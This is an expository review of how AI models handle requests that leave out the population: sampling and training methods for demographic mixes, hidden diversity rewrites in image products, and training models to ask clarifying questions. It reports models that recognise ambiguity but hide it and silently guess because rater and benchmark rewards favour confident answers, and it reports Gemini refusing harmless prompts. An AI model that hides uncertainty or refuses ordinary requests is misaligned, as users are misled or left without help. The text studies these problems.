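Verbalized sampling relies on models being better at describing distributions than at drawing from them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the developer asks for several possible replies in one call, each with a probability. A program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model lists a female engineer at 0.2 and a male one at 0.8, the user gets a female engineer one time in five.

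Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of asking a model for a single draw, including giving it examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning and warning it about its bias. On average, at least 43% of the outputs would have had to change to match the target. When they asked for a list of probabilities instead, the error was 3%, but the prompt stated the target, so the model mostly had to repeat it.

It is better to test whether the model can supply the proportions itself. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o how Americans had answered 100 survey questions. Its stated distributions were off by 22% on average, compared with 46% when it answered as 100 separate simulated people. Verbalized sampling would therefore fix the problem of drawing at random but not the model's mistakes about the population.

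Small models may not benefit much from the method. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that it lowered the error of a model with 1.5 billion parameters only from 0.59 to 0.52, because the probabilities the model wrote down were also wrong. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), the method produced about as much variety as asking for all the answers at once.

### Training a model toward a target

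A developer can also change the model's probabilities through further training. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, gave each trait its own marker, such as 0 for a man and 1 for a woman. They trained the model to produce each marker with the target probability for an occupation, and then to write a reply that fits the marker.

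They tested four small models on 39 occupations in the United States and Britain. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average error over all targets fell from 0.267 to 0.085. For American occupations, the average error in the share of women fell from 31 percentage points to 6 when the target was an equal number of men and women in each occupation, and from 13 points to 9 when the target was the real share.

Stating the target percentages in the prompt raised the average error slightly, to 0.311. Direct preference optimization, a common way to train a model to prefer one reply over another, raised it to 0.333. When the target was equal shares, the model trained this way wrote only one gender for each occupation. That makes sense, because the method rewards the preferred reply and does nothing to keep the model producing the other one 50% of the time.

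These gains came from short requests that asked for the trait directly. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a story about a day in the life of someone in a given occupation, their training didn't improve the gender mix. When the target was equal gender shares in American occupations, Qwen's error was 38 points both before and after training. They suggest that the model's existing associations between gender and jobs are harder to override in longer texts. This is a serious limitation because much of the demand for invented characters is for stories.

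Arabi and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Rewarding a whole group of outputs for having the right mix doesn't work well with the standard method, which compares each output's reward with the group average. If every output gets the same reward, the differences are all zero. Their solution gives output *i* its own reward:

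*Aᵢ* = 2[*q*(*xᵢ*) − *p̂*₋ᵢ(*xᵢ*)]

Here *xᵢ* is the option that appears in the output, *q*(*xᵢ*) is that option's target share, and *p̂*₋ᵢ(*xᵢ*) is its share among the other outputs in the group. Suppose the target is 40% men, but men make up only 5% of the other outputs. An output with a man then gets a reward of 2 × (0.40 − 0.05), or 0.7, and an output with a woman gets 2 × (0.60 − 0.95), or −0.7. Both rewards shrink to zero as the mix approaches the target.

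The new method removed 79% of the excess error on most of the distributions used in training and 36% on types not used in training. Ordinary supervised training on the same targets fitted them more closely, but it lowered the model's score by 10 points on a test of general knowledge and by 23 points on a test of instruction following. The new method barely changed either score.

A second experiment is closer to the problem of invented people. It included survey answers from different countries, and the model had to give one respondent's answer. Training removed 80% to 92% of the excess error when the prompt stated the percentages, and 56% to 69% when the model had to infer them from context, such as the respondent's country. The knowledge score fell by 2.1 points this time. All the answers came from short lists, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work for stories.

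Training also fixes some choices that a program can change easily. A developer would have to retrain Jiang and colleagues' model to switch it from equal shares to workforce shares, but would only have to change a number if a program outside the model made the draw.

### Looking up a target for pictures

*Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) describes target-based prompting, which combines an outside program with a language model that looks up the target. A user asks for pictures of a doctor and chooses a population, such as the United States or the world. GPT-4o returns demographic shares with sources and a confidence score. The program then writes a separate prompt for each group and divides the pictures among the prompts in the same proportions.

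If GPT-4o finds no reliable figures, as for "a smiling person", the program gives each of six skin types an equal share, about 16.7%. The six types come from the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to classify skin. As with any equal split, the result depends on how the scale divides skin tones.

The method worked well in most tests. With one version of the image model Stable Diffusion, under 2% of the pictures for high-status jobs showed people with the two darkest skin types. When the method used equal shares for each demographic group, 30% did. The average error, measured as the sum of squared differences from equal shares of light, medium and dark skin, fell from 0.129 to 0.030. For "a smiling person", over 80% of the original pictures showed people with the two lightest skin types, and the fallback brought the mix close to equal.

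Two rival methods did worse than no intervention, with errors of 0.378 and 0.335. One of them, EntiGen, gave dark skin to 93% of the people in low-status jobs, when the target was a third. Nizam and Davis explain that image models respond strongly to requests for dark skin but barely to requests for light skin, because captions in the training data seldom mention light skin. So even if a program assigns skin tones in the right proportions, the images may not match them.

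The main tests used equal or deliberately skewed shares, so they show that the program can steer pictures towards a target but provide little evidence about how accurate the figures it looks up are. The program also divides a known number of pictures among the groups. If each user asks for only one picture, it can't be divided among six equal groups, so the program would have to pick a group at random.

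### Hidden instructions in image products

Companies have tried to change the mix of people their products depict without asking users to choose a target. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, published on 18 July 2022 and quoted in ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2*, announced one such change. OpenAI said it applied a new technique "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without giving their race or gender, as in "firefighter", so that the pictures would reflect the diversity of the world's population. In its internal tests, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

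OpenAI didn't explain how the technique worked, but the next version, DALL-E 3, showed one way to do it. It used a language model to expand the user's prompt before drawing the picture. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, found that the language model turned "a group of rich people" into a longer description that began with "a diverse group". Slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures they made with this prompt showed some diversity. When they asked for "rich people" without "a group of", the expanded prompt didn't mention diversity.

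They also asked for "a successful person" 20 times. The expanded prompts didn't specify race, gender or age, and all 20 pictures showed a young white man. Adding "diverse" can change the mix of people in a picture of a group, but the word doesn't apply to a single person. To vary the people across separate pictures, the rewriting step would have to choose a trait at random for each one.

Google had the opposite problem in February 2024, when its Gemini chatbot drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War, among other historical errors. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that the company suspended Gemini's pictures of people on 22 February. The next day, Google published an explanation by Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president.

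In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) wrote that Google's users come from all over the world, so someone who asks for football players may want to see a range of people. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time, the model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan said that requests for a specific type of person, or for people in a particular historical or cultural context, should get an accurate response.

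The prompt "A German soldier in 1943" already determines the population because it specifies a country, a year and an army, even though it doesn't mention race. A rule that only checks whether the user has mentioned race or gender will treat this prompt just like "firefighter". Raghavan doesn't say how Gemini should recognise the difference, and some cases are less clear than the soldiers. For example, Baum and Villasenor say that street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should reflect the people typically there if the user wants realism.

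### The cost to historical accuracy

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much instructions to include diverse people reduce accuracy. They collected 756 examples of groups that took part in historical events and used Wikipedia to identify the races or genders involved. People checked a sample of these labels and found about 93% correct. DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion then generated images of each group with and without such an instruction, and software classified the faces.

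For each of seven racial groups, the researchers checked whether DALL-E 3 had correctly included it or left it out. DALL-E 3 was right 65% of the time without a diversity instruction and about 56% of the time with either of the two they tried. Without an instruction, its pictures contained an average of 1.3 more racial groups than the real event, and the instructions raised this to at least two. DALL-E 3's own prompt expansion may explain some of the extra groups in the pictures made without an instruction. If so, the comparison understates how much diversity instructions reduce accuracy. The face classifier may also have mistakenly detected groups that weren't in the pictures.

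Wan and colleagues reduced the problem by having a language model look up who had taken part and add those facts to the prompt. With facts from Wikipedia, accuracy on race rose to 69%, higher than without any diversity instruction, and the excess fell to about one group. Accuracy on gender rose from about 70% to between 78% and 79%. This supports looking for a population in the request before adding any variety, although 69% accuracy on race still leaves many errors.

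In the 2026 test of pictures of "a person", the successors to DALL-E 3 and the 2024 version of Gemini produced faces that software nearly always classified as white. Either Google and OpenAI didn't add diversity instructions to those requests, or the instructions had little effect on pictures of one person.

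## How training and grading lead a model to guess, ask or state

A model may silently guess the population because it fails to detect that the request doesn't specify one, or because its training rewarded guessing. The developer has to improve the model's judgement in the first case and change what training rewards in the second.

### Whether models notice what is missing

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, compared what models notice with what they do. They took 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real search queries that annotators had labelled as ambiguous or clear. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, and AmbigQA also supplied 2,460 specific versions of them. Some of the ambiguous questions depend on place. For example, "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" has different answers in the United States and the UK.

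Su and Cardie tested ten models on the questions in two ways. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, GPT-4.1 classified 75.5% of the ambiguous ones as ambiguous. When asked to answer the same questions, it responded with a clarifying question 0.3% of the time, and no model did so for more than 4.9% of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but have learned to hide it, because training rewards answers that look helpful.

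GPT-4.1 recognises ambiguity less well than the 75.5% suggests, because it also called 51.8% of the clear questions ambiguous. If it had asked the user about every question it flagged, about a third of its clarifying questions would have been unnecessary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet distinguished the two kinds best, flagging 54.8% of ambiguous questions and 30.4% of clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B barely distinguished them, flagging 69.7% and 68.2%. Some of the labels are also debatable. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) points out that AmbigQA counts a question as ambiguous even when its answers are parts of one larger answer, such as "Benito Mussolini" and "the Fascists" for a question about the Italian government in 1922.

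The experiment may also understate how often models would ask in normal use, since Su and Cardie instructed them to answer. It can't show how often models stated an assumption, because "21 in the United States" and "21" both count as plain answers. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

Models asked the user for clarification even less often when they were given Wikipedia passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. A passage about one country can make a question seem unambiguous, which may partly explain why Claude's answers in the WILDSEEK test treated the United States as the default more often with web search than without it.

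Instructions can change how often a capable model asks questions. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024), Herlihy, Neville and colleagues told GPT-4 to ask about important factors that a user had left out and otherwise to answer. It then asked questions when a request for film recommendations was badly underspecified and mostly answered when it wasn't. GPT-4 could therefore already do this and needed only the instruction.

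Smaller models may be unable to tell when a question needs clarifying. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) let Qwen2.5-7B choose at each turn whether to ask or answer. It asked for clarification on 32.9% of ambiguous questions and 41.0% of clear ones. Rewarding that model for asking more, without teaching it when to ask, would mostly produce needless questions.

### What raters reward

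Companies commonly train chatbots on human preferences. Raters compare two replies to the same request, a reward model learns to predict which one they will choose, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to write replies that score well. Herlihy and colleagues describe two differences between what this process optimises and what users need. In simplified form, training maximises

E_raters[U(*θ*, *q*, *a*)]

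and users would be best served by maximising

E_users[U(*θ*, *q*, *a*₁, *o*₁, *a*₂, …)]

Here *θ* is what the person wants, *q* is the request, each *a* is a reply, each *o* is the user's next message and U is how useful the result is. In the first formula, E is an average over what raters imagine users want, and in the second it is an average over what users actually want.

The first formula covers only one reply. A clarifying question hasn't yet led to a useful answer at that point, so a rater who sees only that reply may well prefer an attempted answer. Raters also have to guess what the user wants, and if the question is about nurses' pay, they will probably assume it refers to their own country.

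Suppose ten raters compare two replies to a question about nurses' pay. One reply gives the American figure and the other asks "Which country?" Seven of the raters live in the United States, two in India and one in the UK. The Americans prefer the figure because it answers the question as they understood it. The other three prefer the reply that asks, so the American figure wins 7–3.

Training can turn this majority into something close to a rule. A common kind of reward model assumes that raters choose reply 1 over reply 2 with probability

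1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the replies' rewards. A 70% preference implies a difference in reward of ln(7/3), or 0.85. Training then usually maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If *β* is the weight of the penalty, the best policy multiplies the odds of the first reply by *e*^((*r*₁ − *r*₂)/*β*). With *β* = 0.1, this is (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. A model that initially gave the two replies equally often would now ask only about once in 4,800 times.

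The same raters could also discourage a model from stating its assumptions. Suppose they compare two replies that give the same American figure, but only one begins "In the United States". If six of the seven Americans find these words unnecessary and the other four raters prefer to have them, the reply without them wins 6–4. After training with the same penalty, the model is about 58 times as likely to give that reply as the one that states the assumption.

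Small preferences among raters can also distort the mix of people a model invents. If 55% of raters prefer a story with a female chief executive to an otherwise similar one with a male chief executive, then by the same calculation the share of women among the model's chief executives rises from 50% to 88%. This can happen even if no rater wants 88% or sees more than two stories at a time.

In practice, training stops before it reaches this optimum, and a company can recruit raters in many countries or tell them to reward the model for asking a good question. Herlihy and colleagues offer their account as a conjecture and did not test it by varying the raters. *Location Not Found* reports more American answers after instruction tuning, which is consistent with their account, but longer lists of answers could also explain the increase.

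Herlihy and colleagues cite evidence that raters like long, detailed replies more than users do, since users have to read them. This preference may favour both conditional answers that cover several countries and silent guesses padded with detail. In Herlihy and colleagues' tests, when a request was badly underspecified, GPT-4's direct answers were longer on average than its other types of reply.

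### Judging a question by what happens next

One remedy is to let the conversation continue before anyone chooses a reply. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) includes an example in which GPT-4 and Gemini each answered a question about "football" as if the word had only one meaning, although its meaning depends on the population. A better reply would ask which sport the user means.

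Their method creates one simulated user for each accepted answer to a question. If the model asks for clarification, each user replies according to what they meant, and the model answers again. The clarifying question's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. A direct answer's score is the share it satisfies immediately. If the scores are equal, the direct answer wins, which discourages needless questions.

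With the ten raters above as the users, the American figure would satisfy seven. Asking "Which country?" would satisfy all ten if the model knows nurses' pay in all three countries, so the question now scores higher. If someone asks about the drinking age and could mean France, Spain or Australia, "18" and the question would both satisfy everyone, and the tie goes to "18". Zhang and colleagues also avoid reducing the raters' choices to a single majority label, which would ignore the three raters who were not American.

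They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on 1,960 AmbigQA questions. The new labels improved the match between the models' answers and the expected ones by 4 to 5 percentage points compared with the usual labels, which are based on one reply. A version that could choose between asking and answering decided correctly about 3 points more often than existing methods.

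The method gives each meaning the same weight, however rare it is. If 99% of users mean the United States and 1% mean Canada, the simulation has one user for each. Answering for the United States then scores 50% and asking which country the user means scores 100%, so training favours a question that 99% of users don't need. Even with users in the right proportions, asking would still score higher, by 100% to 99%, because the method considers the nuisance of asking only when scores are tied.

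### CIGAsk: one reward for when to ask and one for what to ask

In 2026, several groups used reinforcement learning to train models to ask. Li, Wu and Meng's method, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct final answer.

One measures how much the user's reply helps. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer *y*\* with and without the reply, and the information gain is

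IG = log P(*y*\* | conversation with the reply) − log P(*y*\* | conversation without it)

Suppose the copy gives the right figure for Indian nurses a probability of 0.3 before the user replies "India" and 0.9 afterwards. The gain is ln 3, or about 1.1. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3 to give a reward of 0.33. If the model had asked "Could you provide more context?" and learned nothing, the reward would be zero. The copy stays frozen so that the measure doesn't change as the model trains. When Li and colleagues used the model being trained instead, the score for final answers fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

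The other reward depends on whether annotators labelled the question as ambiguous.

| Question | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Guessing without asking loses 0.3 on an ambiguous question even if the guess is right, so training no longer gives full credit for luck. But the rewards in the table favour asking. If *b* is the probability that a question is ambiguous, asking earns 0.6*b* − 0.3 on average and not asking earns −0.3*b*, so asking is better whenever *b* is above one third. If not asking on a clear question earned +0.3 rather than 0, the threshold would be one half.

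The main test used PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. A typical ambiguous question asks for an amount without saying whether it means 2018 or 2019. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and measure how much the words in the final answer overlap with those in the correct one. All four methods use Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Answer score | Asks if ambiguous | Asks if clear |
|---|---|---|---|
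| Instructed to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Instructed to ask first every time | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Trained on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The training rewards affected both how often the model asked for clarification and how well it answered afterward. When trained without the reward for when to ask, it asked on only 17.1% of ambiguous questions. Without the information-gain reward, it still asked on 76.3% of them, but its answers after asking were worse.

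Only about 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous, so asking for clarification on 26% of the clear ones would make roughly 61% of the model's clarifying questions unnecessary. The result depends on the underlying model. With Gemma-2-9B, CIGAsk asked for clarification on about 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones, so about 17% of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary.

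After training on PACIFIC, the Qwen model asked for clarification on 9.4% of questions from Natural Questions, the set of Google queries that AmbigQA draws on. Li and colleagues present this as suitable restraint. But AmbigQA's annotators judged more than half of those queries ambiguous, so the model may have failed to recognise gaps unlike the missing years in financial tables. Training a model to ask for missing years may therefore not teach it to ask for other missing details, such as the country.

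The results also depend on the simulated user. GPT-4o played the user and had access to the intended meaning. When a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, replaced GPT-4o, the model trained with CIGAsk asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous questions. The small model answered in line with the user's intent in only one of eight conversations checked. Li and colleagues warn that the labels reflect what annotators consider ambiguous, so the trained model may work less well for groups who phrase things differently. If American annotators label a question about the emergency number as clear, CIGAsk will penalise the model for asking which country the user means.

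### CLEAT: comparing asking with carrying on

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a clarifying question improves the result compared with letting the model continue on its own, so it doesn't need a label for each question. In the paper's example, an assistant has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking about an arrival deadline would help it choose, while asking which airline the user prefers would only reveal something about the user.

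During training, CLEAT stops a conversation at a certain point and continues it several times with the same hidden user goal. Usually, two continuations let the model proceed, two begin with a promising question and one begins with a different question. The value of question *z* at point *h* in the conversation is

*g*(*h*, *z*) = Q(*h*, *z*) − V(*h*)

where Q is the average result after asking and V is the average result after proceeding. A small separate network, the controller, learns to predict this difference. The results also train the model itself. In use, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it only if that value is above zero.

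The value of asking a question depends on the model as well as the question. If a user replies "India" and the model still gives American figures, asking was useless. The question also loses its value if the model gets better at inferring India from a mention of rupees. Huang and colleagues therefore keep updating the controller as the model learns. Freezing the controller early in training lowered the results by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

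Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and tested it on four benchmarks with ten settings, including travel planning, customer service and puzzles. CLEAT had the highest average in all ten. On IN3, a benchmark of vague and complete instructions, it correctly decided whether to ask in 84.0% of cases, compared with 77.5% for training on demonstrations and 73.1% for a version of INTENT-SIM. It asked a question in response to 85.6% of the vague instructions, but the researchers don't report how often it did so for complete ones.

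The model was better at noticing that details were missing than at recovering them. It recovered 67.6% of IN3's missing details, weighted by importance. On another benchmark with missing information, it gave the right final answer in 48.4% of tasks but resolved everything it needed to in only 34.9%, so some of its correct answers depended on guesses.

The rule of asking whenever the value is above zero works only if the value already accounts for the nuisance to the user. CLEAT subtracts a penalty for each question if the benchmark specifies one, and otherwise subtracts nothing. A model trained without a penalty would ask about the country to gain even a tiny improvement. Another weakness is that the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, simulated the user and, where a benchmark needed a judge, also judged the results.

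### Learning to ask with a limited number of questions

Real users may stop answering at any time, so the order of questions matters. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, studied this with image generation. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each and had a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. Qwen3-8B could ask a simulated user about the picture before writing the final description. Its reward was the share of hidden details this description contained.

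The untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details when it could ask one question per detail, and the trained model recovered 78.2%. Without questions, both recovered about 14%, so the training had made the model better at asking but not at guessing.

Training with simulated users who lost patience brought no clear benefit. When tested with impatient users, the model trained this way recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, compared with 69.1% for the model trained with patient users. When the trained models could decide when to stop, they asked fewer questions than there were hidden details, and recovery fell by 7 to 13 points.

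Pranav M R and colleagues also tested the model with people, which the other training studies here did not do. In 456 rounds, 76 participants tried to recreate photographs by writing a request and answering questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.81 questions per round instead of 4.90 and finished in about 440 seconds instead of 534. The pictures also matched the originals slightly better. However, the questions were about 21 words longer on average and the answers about 17 words longer, so each exchange took more effort.

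This study supports training a model to ask good questions more than training it to decide whether to ask. Every training request had something missing, so the model never learned to answer a complete request without asking questions. With the human participants, it kept asking until they stopped it or it reached 15 questions.

### Which populations the simulated users mean

None of these three studies reports results for requests that leave out the population. Their tests mostly concern missing years, travel preferences, task details and the contents of pictures. Li and colleagues also trained CIGAsk on AmbigQA's questions, some of which depend on the country, but they don't report results for those questions separately.

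A researcher could easily adapt these methods by taking questions like LocQA's, giving each simulated user a country and hiding that country from the model, much as Pranav M R and colleagues hid details of a picture. But the researcher would have to decide how many simulated users mean each country, and the model's default would then come from that choice instead of the raters' assumptions.

With the earlier penalties of 2 for a question and 10 for a wrong answer, a model learns to guess if 90% of its simulated users mean the United States, because the average penalty for guessing is then only 1. But it should ask if just 41% of real users mean the United States, which is an estimate from the old WildChat logs for questions in English. Training with an equal number of users from every country would make the model ask too often in a product whose users nearly all live in one place.

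### Grading with and without context

People who grade answers have the same difficulty as raters when the request doesn't say who is asking. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,580 requests from five sets used to test chatbots. Three models agreed that 1,881 of them needed more context. For each of these, a model wrote follow-up questions, such as ones about the user's location, age, culture or purpose, and possible answers to them. Choosing one answer to each question produced an imaginary user.

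Malaviya and colleagues compared three conditions. In the usual one, neither the chatbot nor the grader had any information about the user. In the second, both received the same description of the user. In the third, only the grader received it, so the grades show which users the chatbot's default answer suits. If graders prefer an answer when the user is in Ohio and reject it when the user is in Kerala, the chatbot probably wrote it for someone like the user in Ohio.

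Context raised agreement among AI graders by about 3 to 10 percentage points and among human graders by about 3 to 5. The share of judgements based on surface features such as style fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. In some comparisons between two chatbots, the winner changed.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Chatbot A writes polished answers for Americans, and chatbot B writes plainer ones that cover several countries. Graders prefer A 60% of the time when they have no context. When they are given context, they prefer A for 80% of American users and 20% of others. If 40% of users are American, A wins 44% of comparisons and ranks below B. If 75% are American, A wins 65% and ranks first. Adding context makes each judgement clearer, but the ranking still depends on the mix of users.

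The default answers appeared to suit Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic contexts best. Malaviya and colleagues call this a potential bias because human and AI graders agreed only weakly to moderately about it. Language models also generated the imaginary users, and their output may be skewed towards a particular kind of person. Human reviewers judged about 76% of the follow-up questions important and about 90% of the sets of answers realistic, but these ratings don't show that the imaginary users were as varied as real ones.

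### Benchmarks that accept one answer

Factual benchmarks usually have an answer key, so the grader doesn't have to imagine a user. But whoever wrote the key may have chosen one population for a question that fits several. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) takes its title from a benchmark question that doesn't specify the championship, the date or what "richest" means.

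They used a language model to look for underspecified questions in four well-known benchmarks. It labelled between 15.9% (TriviaQA) and 53.4% (FRAMES) of the questions as underspecified. These figures are rough because the model was right only 71% to 77% of the time on questions with known labels, and most of the TriviaQA questions it labelled as underspecified could be mislabelled.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on underspecified questions than on the others in every benchmark. When a model rewrote the underspecified questions to supply the missing information, GPT-4o's score on Natural Questions rose from 37.0% to 57.3%, and Gemini's on FRAMES rose from 37.1% to 57.5%. Scores improved on every benchmark except TriviaQA. The rewriting model had seen the accepted answers and may have made some questions too easy, so Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle treat the gains as an upper limit.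 Still, some of the original errors were probably answers that were correct for one population but not accepted by the answer key.

A benchmark that accepts only one answer also rewards guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess that is right with probability *p* earns *p* points on average, while a clarifying question earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than asking whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

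Some scoring rules also penalise stated assumptions. CIGAsk's main measure, F1, combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the key with the share of the key's words that appear in the answer. If the key is "21", the answer "21" scores 1. Only one of the five words in "21 in the United States" is in the key, so that answer scores 2 × 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 + 1), or 0.33. Training a model to maximise this score teaches it to leave out the country.

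Accepting several answers doesn't solve the problem, because a model can get full marks for satisfying one group of users. In Su and Cardie's results, GPT-4.1's answers to ambiguous questions counted as correct 53.2% of the time. When it received the specific versions of each question separately, it got every version right for only 21.4% of the original questions.

### A fairer test

A fairer test would use three versions of each request. The ambiguous version is "What do nurses earn?" with no clue to the country. The resolved version has the same wording plus context that shows which country the user means, such as a note from the app that the user works in a hospital in Kerala. The fully specified version is "What do nurses earn in India?"

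Comparing the versions separates faults that a single score combines. If a model gets the fully specified version wrong, it lacks the facts. If it gets only the resolved version wrong, it can produce the figure but didn't use the context. The ambiguous version shows what it does without that context. Su and Cardie's data has ambiguous and fully specified versions, but its retrieved passages describe the topic and contain no information about the user.

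The table applies this test to four imaginary models that know nurses' pay in every country. As in the earlier example, 50% of users mean the United States, 30% India and 20% the UK. A clarifying question or a correction counts as a loss of 2, and a wrong answer that the user doesn't notice counts as a loss of 10. When a stated assumption is wrong, users notice 80% of the time. The second column gives each model's score on the ambiguous version under a conventional benchmark that accepts only the American answer and has a grader who ignores extra words. The other columns show the average loss to users.

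| What the model does | Conventional score | Ambiguous | Resolved | Fully specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the United States silently unless the request names a country | 100% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Always asks which country | 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Uses context if there is any, otherwise asks | 0% | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses context if there is any, otherwise states that it assumes the United States | 100% | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |

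The conventional benchmark gives full marks to the model that guesses the population without saying so, even though that model is the worst of the four for users. It also can't distinguish a model that asks only when it needs to from one that always asks.

The average penalty can hide differences between users. When the model states its assumption, the penalty is 0 for American users and 3.6 for everyone else, while asking a question has a penalty of 2 for everyone. The results should therefore include the penalty for each country and the assumed mix of users. They also depend on how often people notice the stated assumption. If only half do, the average penalty for stating it rises to 3.0 and asking becomes better. Researchers need to measure how often real people notice, because a simulated user who knows the intended country and checks every answer against it would make stating assumptions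 look better than it is.

Testing composition requests requires many outputs for each version of the prompt. The outputs for "Write a chief executive" show the model's default mix of characters. A second version adds that the characters are test data for American payroll software, which shows whether the model can infer a suitable mix. The fully specified version states the proportions, so it tests whether the model can produce them.
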